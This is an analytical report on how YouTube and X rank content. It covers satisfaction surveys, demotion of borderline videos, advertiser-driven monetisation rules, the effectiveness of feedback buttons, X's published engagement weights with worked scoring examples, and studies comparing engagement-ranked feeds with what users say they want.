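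Tubefilter's *YouTube Creator Playbook's Third Edition Focuses On Engagement* describes smarter creators turning away from view counts, guided by YouTube's own handbook. Creators had two reasons to make longer videos, which could collect more watch time and, past ten minutes, could also carry ads in the middle. An anonymous guide for creators, viewsgrowth.pages.dev, describes ten minutes and one second as having been a famous target. *What are you optimizing for?* by Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) uses a switch to optimising for time as an example of how fixing one problem can cause another that is harder to measure: the switch may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

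### Predicting satisfaction from a few answers

Using watch time as a measure favored any video that kept people watching, including videos they later regretted. Goodrow admits staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. Sometime after 2012, YouTube began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and to explain high and low ratings. YouTube counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars.

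Few viewers answer, so YouTube trains a model on their answers to predict how the rest would have rated what they watched. Staff keep some answers out of the training data and check the predictions against them.

Suppose a viewer would probably watch 12 minutes of a video about a celebrity feud and has a 40% chance of giving it four or five stars. The same viewer would probably watch 8 minutes of a repair tutorial and has an 80% chance of rating it that highly. The feud ranks first on expected watch time, but the tutorial ranks first on expected valued watch time, by roughly 6.4 minutes to 4.8. Goodrow doesn't explain how YouTube combines predicted valued watch time with its other predictions, so the tutorial's advantage in practice could be much smaller.

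YouTube sends out millions of surveys a month, according to Social Media Today, but people were already watching a billion hours of video a day in 2017. At that rate, even ten million answers a month would be only one for every 3,000 hours of viewing. Nearly all the "satisfaction" in the ranking is therefore a model's estimate, based largely on behaviour.

The held-back answers used to check the model also come from people who fill in surveys. If people who ignore surveys feel differently about what they watch, the model's predictions could be wrong for them in ways the check would not detect.

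Another weakness of the surveys is that they ask about one video at a time. A viewer might honestly give four stars to each of eight videos and still wish they had stopped after the second. Similarly, in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the bowl of chips, asking someone to rate each chip wouldn't show whether they wanted to eat so many. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of a month's recommendations and asking how well it matches their goals. YouTube's current help page, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, lists long-term satisfaction as one of the system's two goals, alongside finding videos that people want to watch, but doesn't explain how the company measures that satisfaction.

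### Borderline videos, 2019

A video can satisfy its viewers and still be false. Goodrow concedes that some people may be very happy with videos claiming the Earth is flat, so watch time and star ratings would not necessarily count against those videos. In 2019, citing the rise of misinformation, YouTube began demoting "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, such as conspiracy theories and false cures.

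Human evaluators use published guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. Experts such as doctors help with specialised subjects. A model trained on these judgements then rates every video on the site. YouTube can demote a video on this basis even when its system predicts that a viewer wants to watch it. Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction is the most important thing "after responsibility".

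In the United States, people spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Goodrow says these videos now get most of their views by other routes. Creators with an established following could still reach it, but newcomers lost much of their ability to reach new viewers. Goodrow gives no figures on whether creators toned down their videos in response.

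### The 2017 boycott and the rules on ads

Advertisers forced a different kind of change at YouTube in 2017. That February, the Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos, so the brands were helping to fund the people who posted them. In March, the British government, AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and many others suspended their advertising on YouTube. AT&T returned in January 2019 but left again a month later over predatory comments under videos of children.

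The advertisers complained about where their ads appeared. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that platforms often select ads separately from content. YouTube could therefore respond by restricting which videos carried ads, without changing what it recommended.

In April 2017 YouTube stopped placing ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 lifetime views. In 2018 it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. It also tightened its ad guidelines for individual videos and used software to apply them. A video about war, drugs or a recent tragedy could lose some or all of its ads even if it broke none of the site's rules.

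Creators called the result the "adpocalypse". YouTube said that 99% of those who lost eligibility in 2018 had earned less than $100 in the previous year, so most of the many people excluded by the new threshold lost little money. Established creators risked having software flag a video's subject, which could cut the video's revenue to a fraction of the usual amount even if it reached its usual audience.

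Limits on ads can also change what viewers are able to watch. In an invented example, a creator can spend $300 on either a report about a war or a travel video. The recommender would bring the report 200,000 views and the travel video 120,000. At $3 per thousand views, the report would earn $600 and the travel video $360, so the creator makes the report. If the report qualifies only for limited ads, at 50 cents per thousand views, it would earn $100 and lose $200, so the creator makes the travel video instead. The recommender would still bring the report more views, but the creator no longer makes it. Engagement measures don't capture this loss to viewers, because they only record responses to videos that exist.

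In February 2027, YouTube will again raise the amount of viewing that new creators need to receive a share of ad revenue. *YouTube announces changes to creator monetization* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the requirement will double, to 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million views of short videos in 90 days. Existing members of the scheme will keep their eligibility. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice-president, said the aim was for creators to earn a meaningful income rather than "a few cents for that month". But newcomers who meet only the old requirement will receive no ad revenue until they meet the new one.

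### Whether "Not interested" works

Viewers have less influence than advertisers, who can withdraw their money together. A dissatisfied viewer can press a few buttons, and two studies of the buttons' effects reached very different results.

For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 140 simulated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right or antitheism, then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating a single action 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video before and after these attempts. They also surveyed American adults about the buttons YouTube offers for this purpose.

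*Does This Button Work?*, a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, drew on data from 22,722 volunteers who used YouTube. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to their videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, which determined which of YouTube's own signals the button sent, if any. Research assistants judged the similarity of about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a video the volunteer had rejected and one YouTube recommended later. Mozilla used a model trained on their labels to assess the remaining pairs. Engadget reports the share of unwanted recommendations that each control prevented.

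| Control | Simulated accounts: average fall in the topic's homepage share | Volunteers: unwanted recommendations prevented | Surveyed users who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% | 56% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% | 51% |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% | 35% |
| Dislike (a video already watched) | 45% | 12% | 94% |

The results for "Not interested" probably differ because the simulated accounts pressed it repeatedly against a single topic and watched nothing else in the meantime, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when something annoyed them and carried on watching as usual. A determined viewer can apparently clear a topic from the homepage, but an occasional press does little. Liu and colleagues based their percentages on only five accounts for each combination of topic and action, and they found no significant effect on the recommendations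 beside a video.

According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube rejected Mozilla's criticism, saying the method ignored how the controls actually work. Unwanted recommendations were also less common than Mozilla's headline suggests. The full analysis in *Meager and inadequate* shows that even in the group whose button sent YouTube no feedback, only about 2.3% of later recommendations closely resembled a rejected video. The same analysis found that a one-click button more than doubled the rate of feedback without reducing how much people watched, so YouTube could have made the controls easier to use with little loss to itself.

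Without such a button, most people rarely complain. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that 60% of users in a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, flagged at most one in every thousand videos they saw. A system that learns from everything people watch will have far more evidence of what holds their attention than of what they dislike.

In a newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University ran automated accounts on the live TikTok app. Shopifreaks' *TikTok's 'not interested' feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026) reports that, across 90 accounts, pressing the "not interested" button cut unwanted videos by about 84%, against 48% for skipping them, but the topic gradually returned unless the account kept pressing. Liu and colleagues measured YouTube's homepage only at the end of the 40 presses, so their 88% may also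 be temporary.

YouTube has since changed the controls on Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos. In December 2025, Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* described a test that merged "Dislike" with "Not interested" and moved the combined button into a menu. Net Influencer reports that YouTube later dropped the dislike from Shorts and let viewers who choose "Not interested" give a reason. The reasons should make each complaint more informative, but if Mozilla's result holds for Shorts, hiding the button in a menu will lead to fewer complaints.

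### Reposted Shorts, 2018 to 2026

Many Shorts come from aggregators, accounts that cut a funny moment out of someone else's livestream or popular video and post it as their own. YouTube first tried to discourage them by denying a share of ad revenue to channels whose main purpose was to profit from other people's videos, even if they had licensed the videos (Tubefilter, 2018). In July 2025 YouTube updated its guidelines to catch more mass-produced and repetitive videos.

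Withholding ad revenue has little effect on an account that earns its money elsewhere. A Tubefilter newsletter describes a channel, New Man Magic, that gained nearly 1.7 million subscribers in a month with help from re-uploaded videos promoting a smart wristband. To stop a business like that, YouTube has to limit how many people see the channel's videos.

On 1 October 2026 YouTube announced that it would favour original Shorts over re-uploaded ones. Shorts from channels that mostly repost other people's work without what YouTube calls "significant changes" will probably appear in fewer viewers' feeds. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, notes that YouTube will judge each channel as a whole and that it gave no start date, no definition of "significant" and no way for a channel to check its status. Instagram, by contrast, judges accounts over a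 rolling 30 days and shows account holders their status.

The clearest winners are creators whose work the aggregators were copying. Creators can still post clips of their own long videos, and can use other people's if they add commentary, storytelling or distinctive editing (Oberoi, 2026, *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*). In November YouTube extended a tool for cutting long videos into Shorts (Southern, 2026, *YouTube's Clips Tool Turns Podcast Episodes Into Shorts*). Viewers should see fewer repeats. Aggregators lose, and so may fans who post lightly edited highlights and can't tell whether they have changed enough. Outsiders will struggle to measure the effect without a start date.

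Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026) describes an October 2026 trial in six countries that pays invited Shorts creators a monthly bonus for uploading on a consistent schedule, with more for higher views. On its help page, YouTube advises creators to put quality before frequency and promises that the algorithm won't penalise them for taking a break. A creator in the trial who takes a month off may keep their place in the ranking but risks losing the bonus.

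### Do engagement and satisfaction now agree?

Goodrow argues that the parties' interests largely coincide: "Responsibility is good for business." Surveys show that most viewers don't want borderline videos. Many advertisers refuse to appear on them, so YouTube loses a chance to sell an ad whenever someone watches one. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits.

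The tabloid result is the best evidence for this view, and it resembles Facebook's discovery that it could stop counting angry reactions with no measurable loss. But the figure comes from YouTube itself and covers only one type of video. Goodrow also points out that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. This is weaker evidence, because a personalised recommender can succeed by showing a video to the few people who will enjoy it, even if the average viewer would not.

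The 70% fall in 2019 is evidence against the argument. If viewers' behaviour and predicted ratings had already steered the system away from borderline videos, demoting those videos separately would have had little effect. YouTube needed a rule that overrode what some individual viewers appeared to want.

The advertising argument also has a gap because it applies only to videos advertisers avoid. A harmless video that people watch for too long and later regret watching can earn money for its creator and YouTube the whole time. Advertisers have no reason to object, so the viewer's main protection is a survey about a single video.

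Outside audits differ on the emotional tone of YouTube's recommendations. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that recommendations for both long videos and Shorts drifted towards more joyful and less angry content, but also towards more toxic content. Shorts recommendations shifted to highly engaging videos sooner and more strongly than those for long videos. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, gave simulated viewers emotional preferences and found that the system reinforced negative ones. Both findings can be true if YouTube shows most people cheerful videos and shows more gloomy videos to people who choose them. Neither study included a survey of real viewers' satisfaction.

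According to Net Influencer, YouTube now tells Shorts creators to watch their likes and how often people view a video rather than swipe past it. Viewers usually decide whether to swipe in the first moments, so creators trying to reduce swipes have much the same incentive that thumbnails gave them before 2012.

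## X's published ranking code: what the weights reward

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The weights it now publishes are sometimes only days old, but X gives few reasons for them, whereas the Facebook Papers gave outsiders old weights along with staff arguments about them.

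### The releases of 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published code for its For You feed on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. The code didn't include the weights, which Twitter changed often and stored separately, so Twitter listed them in another file. It soon replaced that list with a new one, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

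Musk had promised to keep the published code current, but Social Media Today reports that this didn't happen. In January 2026 he promised that X would release all the code that selects posts and ads, and would update it every four weeks, as quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The first release came on 20 January, and the next major one almost four months later.

The January code described a rebuilt system. Its core is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. The transformer uses a viewer's recent likes, replies and other actions to predict what the viewer will do with each new post. The January code named the weights but omitted their values. The May release added ad placement and a small trained model. On 13 August X published the weights it uses in production (Antipov, 2026,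 *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the May code, announces that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". This refers to the information that goes into the model. X's staff still choose what each predicted action is worth.

The table compares the two sets of weights. The 2023 figures come from Social Media Today and Landian News. The 2026 figures are the same in both sources used, Antipov and the digital agency Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

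| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 between people who follow each other |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| Sending by direct message | Not listed | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −74 for negative feedback of several kinds | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | Not listed separately | −58.8 |
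| Blocking the author | Not listed separately | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged. An ordinary reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023 and 10 times in August 2026. By then, the large bonus for drawing the author into a conversation was gone. Among actions by people who aren't the author's mutual followers, the highest positive weight was for copying a post's link, which people usually do to send it to somebody outside X.

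Each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it, according to a comment in the August code that Foreground Digital points out. These ratios therefore don't reflect the company's values alone. Few people copy links, so the predicted probability of that action is tiny and needs a large multiplier to have any effect.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

The weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Within a day of the August release, people on X had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code explaining this on 14 August.

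X says reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 to the score and the report term subtracts about 0.012. The report term changes the score less than half as much, even though the report weight is 468 times as large.

Actual reports still matter because the model learns from them. According to Antipov, X says that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and that ranking counts negative reactions only from people who saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it together should therefore have little effect on the post's ranking. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed walkthrough of the August code, cautions that mass reporting could still influence moderation and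 other systems outside the formula.

### Two posts scored with the August weights

A hypothetical viewer follows two accounts that don't follow back. One posts a photo of a restored steam engine, and the other posts that people who bring children to restaurants are selfish. This example uses X's weights but invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Complaint: chance | Complaint: points |
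|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Mute author | −58.8 | 0.01% | −0.006 | 0.05% | −0.029 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| **Total** | | | **0.049** | | **0.064** |

The complaint ranks first, although the viewer is four times as likely to like the photo and three times as likely to mark the complaint "not interested". This order depends on the model predicting rare events accurately. If the chance of "not interested" were 0.4% instead of 0.3%, the complaint would score 0.021 and the photo would rank well above it.

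The example leaves out the time the viewer spends looking at each post, which X weights at 0.004 per predicted second. If the model expected the viewer to spend ten seconds longer on the complaint, that would add 0.04 to its score, nearly as much as the photo's entire score, though how X scales its predictions could change this. In 2023, Narayanan praised Twitter for apparently not predicting whether people would pause over a post, because such predictions favour things people can't help staring at. X has since added a prediction of this kind.

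X's staff knew that the reply weight rewarded arguments. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who wrote in August that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. To address this, X began in July to give the reply prediction more weight on posts from friends. Bier described the change as a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, which quadruples it, and does so only for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other.

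If both accounts in the example followed the viewer back, the photo would gain 0.06 and the complaint 0.60, because the bonus is proportional to the chance of a reply. The bonus may well reduce how many arguments between strangers people see, by moving friends' posts above them, but it doesn't help a calm post compete with an angry one from the same friend.

### What happens after the sum

X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request, selects 50 and shows about 35. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists, in order, several rules that X applies after computing the weighted sum and before showing the feed. First, if a post's predicted negatives outweigh its positives, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, so it ranks below every post with a better balance.

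In August, X could also raise one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. This helps newcomers get seen when the model has little evidence that anyone likes their posts because hardly anyone has seen them. It also helps X find new creators. By early December the limit was reportedly 50,000 followers, and X showed such posts only to people who read their language. The higher limit lets more creators benefit, but an author with 200 followers may now be competing for that place with one who has 40,000.

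The author-diversity penalty then reduces the scores of repeated posts by one person. The formula, which *x algo scoring* quotes from the early 2026 code, is

multiplier = (1 − floor) × decayⁿ + floor

where n is the number of that author's posts already ranked above this one. With X's settings of 0.5 for the decay and 0.25 for the floor, the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Viewers get more variety and other creators get more room, at the expense of anyone who posts in bursts. An author can avoid most of the penalty by spacing posts out, since it applies only to posts competing for the same batch.

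X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. This favours creators who already have a following and respects the viewer's choice of whom to follow. In the example, if the complaint came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.064 to 0.048, just below the photo's. The same discount applies to replies and reposts by accounts the viewer does follow. A final adjustment for variety selects high-scoring posts that aren't too similar to one another.

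A separate set of safety rules decides whether X can show a post at all. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, since following the author removes 26 of the checks. One of the stricter checks uses a spam detector tuned to miss as little spam as possible, so it also catches more innocent posts. Viewers see less junk from strangers, but a creator whose posts are wrongly flagged can lose nearly all access to new readers while still getting responses from followers.

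X's code accounts for advertisers' interests after it has ranked the posts. The default ad-placement code separates posts that are safe for brands to appear beside from those that aren't, then builds groups of ads and posts from the safe ones. This can change the order of ordinary posts, so a distressing news report can move in a viewer's feed to keep an ad away from it. YouTube responded to a similar demand from advertisers by taking ads off certain videos, without changing its recommendations.

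X sometimes inserts a survey at the 12th place in the feed, but the weights that Foreground Digital lists include none for the viewer's predicted answer. YouTube does predict the star ratings viewers would give.

### Revisions from August to December 2026

X kept changing the weights after August. It reportedly raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" four times by early December. The weight for a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, before late November.

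| Date in 2026 | "Not interested" | Like | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | 0.5 | 86.4 |
| Late September | −47.52 | 0.5 or 0.708 | 95.0 or 67.1 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 0.5 or 0.708 | 104.5 or 73.8 |
| Late November | −53.07 | 0.708 | 75.0 |
| Early December | −55.72 | 0.708 | 78.7 |

(The table assumes that the like weight rose in a single step.)

Each change to the penalty increased it, first by exactly 10% twice, then by 1.5% and 5%, for a total of 29%. These look like the adjustments of a team tuning a system. Facebook also changed its weight for the angry reaction in steps that it didn't reverse.

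Relative to the like weight, however, the penalty shrank by about 9%, because the like weight rose by 42%. The figures rule out a swing in the penalty between August and December, but the ratio of the penalty to the like weight may have swung, depending on when X raised the like weight. If X raised it early, the ratio dropped and then rose slowly. If X waited until November, the ratio climbed past 100 and then fell by almost a third.

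Other actions also came to count for less relative to likes. Copying a link still had a weight of 20 in December, but that was 28 times the weight of a like, down from 40. The weights for muting, blocking and reporting hadn't changed either.

These modest changes reverse the order of the two invented posts. With the December weights for likes and "not interested", and the August weights for everything else, the photo scores 0.061 and the complaint 0.033. The photo gains from the higher like weight, and the complaint loses more from the higher penalty. If the reply weight stayed at 5, the revisions helped creators of widely liked posts and hurt those who rely on arguments. X may have had a more technical reason, such as raising the like weight to compensate for a new version of the model that predicts lower probabilities of likes.

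Musk announced on 20 October that X would rely less on signals such as likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X could do this despite the higher like weight by changing which posts it considers or what it does after scoring them. The published weights alone are therefore a poor guide to whether X made the change.

In November X also added labels for posts that appear to push people to reply, share or click. A Grok-based spam check assigns the labels, and a labelled post is supposed to lose the points it would earn for the action it solicits. If the complaint about restaurants ended with "Prove me wrong in the replies!" and received such a label, it would lose its 0.200 points for replies and its score would fall below zero. Without that invitation, the post might avoid the label and still provoke nearly as many people.

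By early December, X was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it built a feed. It had not published the last switch, which determines whether the ranking removes the credit, so the code doesn't show whether the feature is on. X has probably turned it on, because looking up 200 labels per request would be wasteful if nothing used them.

### What the code can't show

The most important missing piece is the trained model. The published formula shows how X uses a predicted 4% chance of a reply, but not why the model predicts 4% for one post and 0.4% for another. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch, in an interview that Slashdot excerpts, that people could run the ranker outside the company. They can do so with synthetic data and smaller versions of the model, which helps them check how the ranker works but won't reproduce anyone's feed.

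Narayanan argued in 2023 that data matters much more than code here, because two algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Releasing the data, however, would expose users' private behaviour. The rebuild has made the problem worse. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, interprets earlier versions of the code as openly favouring Musk's own posts, and argues that any political bias now sits inside the trained model, where nobody can find it by reading. It argues that populists provoke more reactions, so a model trained on reactions will learn to promote them, but testing this requires measuring what people see.

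*What's missing* (2026), a short inventory of the August release, lists several other parts that remain private: the instructions given to Grok's classifiers, some of the safety rules, the cutoffs for several of them (which X replaced with the dummy value 9.99), and the ad auction. Outsiders can therefore see how X keeps ads away from certain posts, but not how it chooses the ads or what it charges for them, even though Musk's January promise covered advertising code. As a result, the release reveals less about advertisers' interests than about those of users, creators or X itself.

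The published weights may not apply to everyone. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026) found that the weights in the May code are settings that X can change while the system is running, without releasing new code. Some settings also vary between experimental groups. Some of the published code is inactive, including a rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, a ratio X treats as a sign of negativity.

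John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget after the January release that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it to audit the feed. X addressed part of this criticism in August by releasing the weights and the code that trains the model. It also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which shows some users a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' reach over the past month.

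Neither shows whether the published code is the code X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to publish the company's entire codebase and then invite outside reviewers to check this. Reviewers with access to X's servers could compare the published code with the running code directly, but anyone else has to rely on X's word or on experiments with the feed.

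## Experiments on X's feed: engagement against what users say they want

X's published code shows how much weight the company gives a reply or a like, but not what people see as a result or whether they want it. Three groups of researchers have investigated this without X's help, using browser extensions to record volunteers' feeds. They collected their data in February 2023, the summer of 2023 and the autumn of 2024. The effects they found may have grown or shrunk since, because X introduced a new system in January 2026 and changed how it rewards replies that July.

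### An engagement feed against a chronological one

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's algorithmically ranked feed with the newest tweets from the accounts a person followed. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from followed accounts at the same time. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with the two lists shuffled together. More than half took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. The researchers preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results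 afterwards.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed. Participants rated the anger in each tweet from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and the average was 0.55 in the ranked feed and 0.35 in the chronological one. The difference is 0.47 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between different people's chronological feeds. For political tweets alone, it was 0.75 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the author's political opponents, compared with 38%.

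The ranked tweets made readers feel worse about the opposing political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. They also made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious. But readers felt happier too, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that stirred emotion of any kind.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. To find out whether people preferred that feed, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They scored a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1. The ranked feed averaged 0.53 and the chronological feed 0.51, a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, the ranked feed scored lower than the chronological feed, at 0.47 compared with 0.52, a difference of 0.18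 standard deviations.

Users still rated the political tweets the algorithm picked positively on average. The average of 0.47 means that "yes" answers outnumbered "no" answers by 47 percentage points. Anger may also not explain all of the lower rating. About 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed came from the reader's political opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, and people may have wanted fewer tweets from opponents.

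The ranking also changed which accounts people saw. In their preprint, Milli and colleagues report that news outlets such as Reuters and the New York Times, which post constantly, dominated the chronological feeds. The ranked feeds showed far fewer of them, and the average number of links per tweet fell from 0.40 to 0.11. Elon Musk's account gained the most, appearing 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, nearly five times as often as the next, the US president's official account. During the study, Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The study's data don't show why his account appeared so often.

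### What people would pick for themselves

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that participant had rated, breaking ties at random. The table gives average ratings for the three feeds.

| Measure | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
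| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Tweets attacking the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Wish to see such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The stated-preference feed was calmer than Twitter's, but much of the improvement came from mixing in chronological tweets. Ten tweets drawn at random from the same pool would have averaged about 0.45 for anger in the tweet and 0.36 for the reader's anger, with about 10% attacking opponents. Choosing by stated preference lowered these figures only a little further, as people rejected some angry tweets but kept plenty of others. It had a larger effect on happiness, which would have averaged about 0.99 in a random draw.

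The score in the last row is high partly because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers they used to calculate the score. A platform that had to predict the answers would probably score lower.

Ranking by stated preference also showed users fewer partisan tweets than Twitter's ranking did, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by their political opponents. Users saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side. Their feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Anyone who wants voters to hear from both sides might consider the stated-preference feed worse, even though it gave users more of what they asked for.

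This drawback may be avoidable. Users had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied, and the feed could show any of the tied tweets and match users' stated preferences equally well. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that didn't attack opponents, the feed contained much less hostility and no extra material from the reader's own side. Malthouse and colleagues' online grocer had similar freedom to choose between products that were near-substitutes.

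The study has other limits. Its participants were younger than typical Twitter users and more likely to be Democrats. The pool of twenty tweets was far smaller than what a platform can draw on, and it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side for people to choose.

### Users' values and the posts X amplified

What people want from individual tweets may differ from what they care about in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied what users care about in life in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant was profiled on a standard list of 19 human values, including caring, tradition and achievement. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed.

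The researchers then took the posts from accounts each person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the person's For You feed, an effect they call amplification. They compared the order of each participant's own values with the order in which the feed amplified them, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

The average correlation was −0.150, while the posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.302 with users' values. People had evidently chosen accounts that suited them, and the algorithm's selection from those accounts then went slightly against their values.

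A correlation of −0.150 is weak, and an example with four values shows what such a figure can mean. If someone ranks caring first, followed by independence, tradition and achievement, and the feed boosts independence most, followed by tradition, achievement and caring, the correlation is −0.2. The feed keeps three of the values in the person's order but puts the most important one last.

| Rank correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
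|---|---|---|
| Amplified posts, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplified posts, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What users believed X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The preregistered replication again found a clear difference between the parties, but the sign of the result for Republicans changed. X's feed conflicted with Democrats' values in both samples and was close to neutral for Republicans. Both groups thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

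Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet Twitter's 2023 weights gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. At those weights, seven replies would count about twice as much as 93 likes. The algorithm would then show people more posts of the kind they had argued with, which would provoke more replies. Under the weights X published in August 2026, an ordinary reply counts as much as ten likes, so this loop should be weaker now, though it is still possible.

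The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, so if 6.8% of these were replies, the pattern is based on about 65 replies. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study's figures for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, suggest the opposite.

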